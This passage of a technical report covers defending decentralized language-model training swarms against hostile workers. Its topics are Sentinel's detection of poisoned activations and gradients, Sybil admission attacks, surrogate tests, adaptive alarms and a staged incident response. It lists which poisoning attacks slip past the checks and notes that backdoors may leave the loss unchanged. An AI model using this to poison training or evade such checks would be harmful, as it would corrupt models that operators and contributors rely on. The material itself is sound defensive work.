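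When a verifier flags a worker, it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch, so they don't flag honest workers for errors the first worker caused. It also substitutes the running average for the missing gradients so that training can continue. A worker is removed after five violations, or immediately if an output is more than 100 times the limit. A hundred clean steps cancel one violation, which protects workers with occasional faults.

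In the main experiment, 128 workers in 16 stages trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the workers in each stage were hostile, and a quarter of those attacked at the same time. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Hostile workers caught | Final loss with Sentinel | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
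| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Subtle noise in activations | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Signs flipped in 1% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Sentinel caught every attack that would have destroyed the model. The researchers consider the effect of the missed attacks limited, and their theory predicts that an error small enough to escape detection can do only limited harm. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. That might be enough for a rival who only wants to make the model worse.

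Larger tests gave mixed results:

- With 176 workers and a model of 4 billion parameters, Sentinel caught 69% of the hostile workers, and the loss was 3.71 compared with 3.67 without an attack.
- With 256 workers, it caught everyone who sent random values or old activations, but only 26% of those who added random noise to their activations.
- With 128 workers spread over distant cloud machines and a mixture of attacks, training continued normally, whereas the same attacks disrupted an unprotected run.

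An operator should also expect some wrongful bans. When 37.5% of workers were hostile and used a mixture of attacks, between 8% and 18% of the workers Sentinel flagged were honest. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and old activations, most of the flagged workers were honest. Wrongful bans are a serious problem in a small swarm, where each stage has few workers to spare.

Sentinel needs a trusted operator to run the first and last stages and the verifiers. All workers must also be honest for roughly the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers build a baseline of what is normal. These requirements are realistic for a company-run swarm, since verifiers don't need graphics cards and the researchers estimate that they cost about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

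The method also needs an honest majority in every stage, which a Sybil attack can break. In a middle stage of Pluralis-8B, eight hostile contributors would have made up half of the 16 or so peers. If the admission server had placed contributors at random, 16 hostile ones among the 60 would have had less than a 1% chance of getting eight into at least one of the five middle stages. With 20 hostile contributors, the chance would have been nearly 5%. Sentinel's detection also held up only while no more than 60% of the hostile workers attacked together. Beyond that, it flagged many more honest workers.

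Sentinel checks only what passes between stages. The workers within a stage still average their gradients or weights, so that step also needs clipping or another robust average. In a test that combined Sentinel with Krum, a rule that selects the gradients closest to their neighbours, the system caught 81% of the hostile workers, and the two methods didn't interfere with each other.

The trainers in Pluralis-8B would have been a natural place for verifiers, but Pluralis-13B no longer routes batches through trainers. To use Sentinel in Pluralis-13B, each worker could sign its outputs, and the receiving worker could forward a random sample to a verifier run by the operator. The signatures would stop a hostile receiver from fabricating evidence against an honest sender, but a receiver colluding with a hostile sender could still leave the bad outputs out of the sample.

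## Testing the defences and responding during a run

The operator has to choose clipping limits, timeouts and alarm thresholds, and a bad choice can exclude honest peers or let an attack through. Mistakes do the least harm if the operator finds them on a test swarm, before any volunteers have joined. Once the run is open, the operator needs a record of normal activity for comparison and a plan for responding when something goes wrong.

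### Surrogate tests on ordinary processors

A full rehearsal of a large run would need a graphics card for every peer. Before Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues instead ran surrogate tests, in which a small stand-in model puts the same load on the network as the real one. They replaced the model's Transformer blocks with linear layers, which run on ordinary processors. Artificial delays gave each step a realistic length, dummy parameters brought the averaged data up to its real size, and the data passing between stages kept its real dimensions. This setup can run a single stage on its own, so a useful test needs about 20 nodes.

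The main test had four workers, representing Pluralis' own machines, and 16 simulated contributors, which sent slices for averaging but didn't act as reducers. All 20 were in one data-centre zone, where software limited the contributors' bandwidth and delayed their messages. The test covered seven round-trip delays from 0 to 120 milliseconds at 200 megabits per second, then bandwidths of 50 and 100 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds.

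At 200 megabits per second, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds failed. More failed on slower connections, but nearly all the data came back in every test. Rounds at 200 megabits per second took less than 30 seconds on average at every delay, but more than two and a half times as long with a 120-millisecond delay as with none.

The failure rate at first rose with the delay, then fell because longer delays slowed the pipeline, so training batches used less bandwidth and left more for averaging. An operator who looked only at failed rounds might therefore choose settings that make the swarm slower. Avraham and colleagues also measured throughput before they set the run's entry limits.

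These tests are more reliable for rejecting settings than for approving them. The simulated connections had steady bandwidth and no sudden delays, so a setting that fails on them will almost certainly fail on home connections. Timeouts were frequent in the live run even though contributors met the entry limits.

### Adding hostile peers to the test

The simulated contributors had poor connections, and some shut down mid-round, but all of them followed the protocol. To test security, the operator has to add peers that break the protocol.

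The 2020 tests of GossipSub, the broadcast protocol, are a good example to follow. Vyzovitis and colleagues ran the production code with up to 40 connections to Sybils for every connection to an honest node. In one scenario, hostile nodes forwarded everything except one victim's messages, which is hard to detect because the nodes otherwise appear to behave very well. The tests also had a clear pass condition, because a block in the Filecoin network has to reach the miners within six seconds. A training swarm needs similar conditions, taken from its threat model, and some suggestions follow.

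| Hostile behaviour | What the test needs | Suggested pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| A flood of new identities | The real admission service and many lightweight peers | Fakes stay below the planned share of every averaging group |
| Surrounding a newcomer | The real bootstrap and connection code | The newcomer stops averaging after two failed progress checks |
| Hiding or falsifying records | The real coordination system at its planned size | Honest peers take their next step within the maximum waiting time |
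| Stalling just inside the time limits | The real averaging code | At least 85% of expected peers complete each round |
| Sending harmful gradients | A small language model on graphics cards | The loss returns to its normal curve after the swarm removes the attackers |

The last test can't use linear stand-ins, because they don't show how much damage a false gradient does to a language model. Someone who didn't build the defences should choose the attacks, and the operator should repeat each test many times. If a defence holds in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If it holds in 60 trials in a row, the upper limit is about 5%.

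All of these tests belong on an isolated network with its own bootstrap nodes, run name and signing keys, so that no test peer can join the live swarm. Experiments on a live network can disrupt it for other users. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the people controlling a botnet called Kimwolf tried in February 2026 to add 700,000 infected devices to I2P, an anonymity network with only 15,000 to 20,000 devices on a given day. They apparently wanted a backup channel for controlling the botnet, and said they had disrupted I2P by accident. The infected devices couldn't pass on data, and many users could no longer reach honest nodes. About a week later, I2P was still running at roughly half its normal capacity.

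### What Pluralis-8B looked like on an ordinary day

The best public baseline for an open training swarm comes from Pluralis-8B, which had 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days. Both totals count events, so a peer that left and rejoined is counted more than once.

| Measure | Ordinary level | Largest exception |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | About 17 a day | 107 on 20 May, when places were still free |
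| Departures | About 17 a day | A large group at once, around step 40,000 |
| Different contributors seen in a day | About 70, for 60 places | 108 |
| Data reaching the reducers in a middle stage | 99–100% on average | Brief dips around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000 |
| Averages reaching the worst-served peer in that stage | Often 75%, sometimes nothing | Dips at the same three times |
| Gap in step numbers between stages | Grew slowly through the run | 540 steps at the end |

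The averaging figures show where the failures occurred. When one of a stage's 16 peers failed to send its data, a reducer received about 94% of what it expected. The 75% in the table means a peer got averages back from three of the four reducers. Pluralis' own machines almost always got everything, and Avraham and colleagues think network problems among contributors most likely caused the three dips.

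An alarm with a fixed threshold would have wrongly flagged much of this as an attack. The five middle stages together held about 430 rounds a day. If each of a stage's 12 contributors fails independently in 1% of rounds, an alarm set to go off when at least two fail in the same round would do so about three times a day. If a few bad connections raised the failure rate to 5%, it would go off about 50 times a day without any attacker. A percentage threshold has a similar fault, because one absent peer leaves a group of 16 at 94% but a group of eight at 88%. Ordinary departures could therefore shrink a group until a single failure sets off an alarm with a 90% threshold.

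A fixed threshold can also miss an attack. When a run is full, joins only replace departures, so an attacker who takes a third of the free places every day doesn't change the number of joins.

Alarms should therefore adjust to the state of the swarm. The operator can compare joins with the number of free places, and failures with the group's size and its record over the past week. The operator can also use its own machines as a control. If they fail in the same rounds as the contributors' machines, the cause is more likely to be a reducer or a shared network than a few bad peers. The operator should also check who the newcomers are, even when the number of joins is normal.

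All of this requires records of the network's past state. Records in a hash table disappear when they expire, so Agora's Health Monitor copied them to a database at regular intervals, which let Pluralis reconstruct who had been present at any time. During the I2P incident, b10c (2026), who monitors Bitcoin nodes, had measurements of the nodes' address tables from before and after the flood, which showed that the number of I2P addresses known to work had been falling slowly since the trouble began on 3 February. The operator of a swarm should start saving such snapshots on the first day, because nobody can recreate them later.

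### Telling an attack from an accident

The table gives a first check for each of four common symptoms.

| Symptom | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surge of joins | The run has just opened, or peers are returning after an outage | One party is adding fake identities | Give every newcomer different work at the same moment and count the correct answers |
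| Missing records | The authors have lost their connections, or the hash table is slow | Nodes close to the key are hiding records | Contact the authors directly and look up a control record under another key |
| Disagreement about progress | Newcomers are warming up, and their samples don't count yet | Peers are reporting false steps or samples | Compare each peer's count with the batches that others sent it |
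| Repeated partial rounds | Contributors' connections keep breaking | Peers are stalling on purpose | See whether the same peers fail together and still return training batches on time |

**Surges.** The simultaneous test shows roughly how much hardware is behind the new identities, but not how many people own it or what they want. The operator should also check how many of the accounts it has seen before. In Pluralis-8B, 106 of the 208 internet addresses that gained admission did so more than once, so a large group made up entirely of new accounts is suspicious, though a popular news story could also bring in a hundred new people.

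**Missing records.** To tell a slow hash table from an attack on one key, the operator can store a few harmless control records under random keys. A slow table delays lookups of every key, whereas an attacker near one key affects only the records stored there. If the control records arrive promptly while the progress record is missing, the operator can then check whether nodes are crowded unusually close to the progress key. With the central Metadata Store that Pluralis now uses, the operator can search the store's logs instead. If the record never arrived, the fault is probably in the peer or its connection. If it arrived but other peers can't read it, the fault is in the store.

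Newcomers that are warming up widen the gap in progress between stages. Within a stage, peers share one progress count, and any peer more than three steps behind it has to catch up before its weights are included again. A wide spread in progress among a stage's full members therefore needs another explanation, such as a false report or records that some peers can't read.

**Partial rounds.** If two peers each fail 10% of their rounds independently, they should fail together in about 1% of rounds, or less than once a day. If they fail together ten times a day, they probably have something in common, such as an owner, a hosting company or a faulty reducer. The operator can tell these causes apart by comparing the peers' accounts and addresses and by having them send their data to a different reducer for a few rounds.

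An operator can respond before knowing whether a disruption is deliberate, because the first two steps are easy to reverse and would have been as appropriate for Kimwolf's accident as for an attack.

### The response, in order

**Pausing admission** keeps the problem from growing while the operator investigates. Agora's operators can change the join rate and the maximum number of contributors without restarting the admission service. The pause should apply only to new identities. If it also stopped credential renewals, honest peers would lose access, and if it kept out established contributors whose connections had dropped, the honest share of the swarm would shrink. A pause makes people wait longer to join, and the median wait in Pluralis-8B was already 5.8 hours. At that run's departure rate, the number of contributors would also fall by about 7% during a six-hour pause.

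To **pin trusted peers**, the operator publishes a signed list of its own machines and of contributors with a long, clean record. Every peer stays connected to some machines on the list and reads coordination records from the operator's copies. The reducers give zero weight to data from peers that joined after the trouble began, and stop waiting for it. An honest newcomer can still receive averages and keep its copy of the model up to date, but its work has no effect on the shared model for now. The list also favours older peers, some of which may belong to a patient attacker.

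**Prune.** The operator then saves the records and logs of the peers that failed a test or sent provably false data, and removes those peers. This is the first step that can seriously hurt an honest contributor. A wrongly removed peer would have to wait for a place and then catch up for 500 steps, or about seven hours at Pluralis-8B's speed. Under the contributor scoring that Pluralis describes, it would earn no credit for computation during the first 400 of those steps. If the evidence is weak, leaving the peer at weight zero is better than removing it.

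**Restoring a checkpoint**, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, discards everyone's work since it was made, so the operator should do it only if the model has suffered damage that training won't repair. Stalled rounds and lost peers don't justify it, since Pluralis-8B recovered by itself after the mass departure. A loss that stays high after pruning does justify it. Proof that hostile peers sent false gradients while their weights counted also justifies it, even if the loss is normal, because a hidden backdoor may not raise the loss.

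The right checkpoint to restore is the last one saved before any of the removed peers could influence the average, which may be much earlier than the first alarm. The Pluralis-8B run saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the newest was up to seven hours old. In seven hours, the run trained on about 4.2 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the total.

A pipeline makes this harder, because every stage has its own step count. If two stages are 540 steps apart, their copies labelled "step 40,000" could have been saved seven and a half hours apart. Snewin reports that Node0-7.5B matched the copies of its stages by clock time for this reason. Saving all stages at the same moment would make a clean restore easier.

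The step counter can also undo the recovery. Agora's peers treat the highest reported step as the current one, so if a single leftover peer still reported the old, higher number, all the restored peers would treat themselves as out of date and none would contribute to the average. The restored run should use a new run name and new credentials so that old records no longer count. Node0 had a procedure for going back to an earlier checkpoint but never needed it in the live run, so the operator should practise a full restore on the test swarm and time it.

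**Readmission should be gradual.** Established contributors return first, then newcomers who passed the tests, a few per stage at a time. The limit should be low enough that the stage could still train if every newcomer were hostile. This makes honest newcomers wait longer. But if readmission is much slower than ordinary departures, the swarm shrinks and each remaining fake peer gains influence.

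### An example with 150 new identities

Suppose an invented run has 300 peers in ten stages of 30. The operator runs four machines in each stage, and the other 260 peers are contributors. Between 10:00 and 11:00 one morning, 150 new identities join. The example assumes the following:

- Contributors leave at the same rate as in Pluralis-8B, which comes to about three an hour, and about three new ones normally join in that time.
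- The run has no limit on its size, and the admission service spreads newcomers evenly over the stages.
- A step takes 50 seconds, and the reducers enforce a weight of zero for a newcomer's first 500 steps.
- The operator saves all stages together every 500 steps, most recently at 08:00.
- Unknown to the operator, 120 of the newcomers are fakes that share 12 graphics cards, and 30 are honest people who read about the run in the news.

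The surge is about 50 times the normal rate. Each stage now has 45 peers, a third of them new. The operator has to plan for the possibility that all 150 new peers are hostile. If they all stalled once they were full members, only 67% of the peers in each stage would complete a round. But the first arrivals won't have any weight until 16:57, so the operator has almost six hours to sort them.

| Time | Action | Fakes present | Honest newcomers present | Cost to honest contributors |
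|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Pause admission | 120 | 30 | About three people an hour have to wait |
| 11:05 | Pin the 300 established peers | 120 | 30 | None until 16:57, because newcomers have no weight before then anyway |
| 11:30 | Test all newcomers at once and prune | 36 | 28 | Two honest newcomers lose their places |
| From 17:00 | Give weight to three newcomers an hour, up to 40 | 36 | 28 | About ten honest newcomers wait longer than the rest |

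In the test, each newcomer has 90 seconds to finish a different task, which takes the slowest permitted card 60 seconds. The attacker's cards are twice as fast, so each finishes three tasks in time, and 36 fakes pass. Two honest newcomers fail because of poor connections. The operator's 40 machines can recompute all 150 tasks in about four minutes, even if each machine is only as fast as the slowest permitted card.

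A more lenient rule would protect honest newcomers but help the attacker. If the operator ran the test three times and required two passes, fewer than one honest newcomer would fail on average. But the attacker could produce 108 correct answers over the three tests, enough for 54 fakes to pass. In this case the strict rule is better, provided the two honest newcomers who failed can apply again.

The operator still can't tell the remaining 36 fakes from the 28 honest newcomers, so the next limit can't depend on telling them apart. If one of a stage's 30 established peers is absent and four newcomers all stall, 29 of 34 peers complete the round, which is just over 85%. With five newcomers, the share drops to 83%. The operator therefore gives weight to at most four newcomers per stage, or 40 in all. If it picks them at random, about 22 will be fakes, with no more than four in any stage. Phasing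 them in at three an hour takes about 13 hours and roughly keeps pace with departures. The other 24 stay at weight zero until the first 40 have had a clean record for several days.

The operator doesn't need to restore a checkpoint, because no newcomer's weights counted before the operator acted. If the operator had noticed nothing until 20:00, the fakes could have been changing the model for three hours. Restoring the last clean checkpoint, from 14:57, would then have discarded about five hours of work by 260 contributors, or 1,300 contributor-hours.

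The example depends heavily on the long catch-up phase. Pluralis's newer *Running Agora* guide gives a phase of only 70 steps, though it still tells contributors to expect several hours. At 50 seconds a step, 70 steps would take 58 minutes, and the first fake identities would have gained weight before 11:00. A run with a short catch-up phase needs an automatic limit on joins. A limit of 15 an hour would have stopped this surge at 10:06, with 135 identities still in the queue. But on a day like Pluralis-8B's busiest, when 107 peers joined, the same limit could have kept honest newcomers waiting for up to seven hours.
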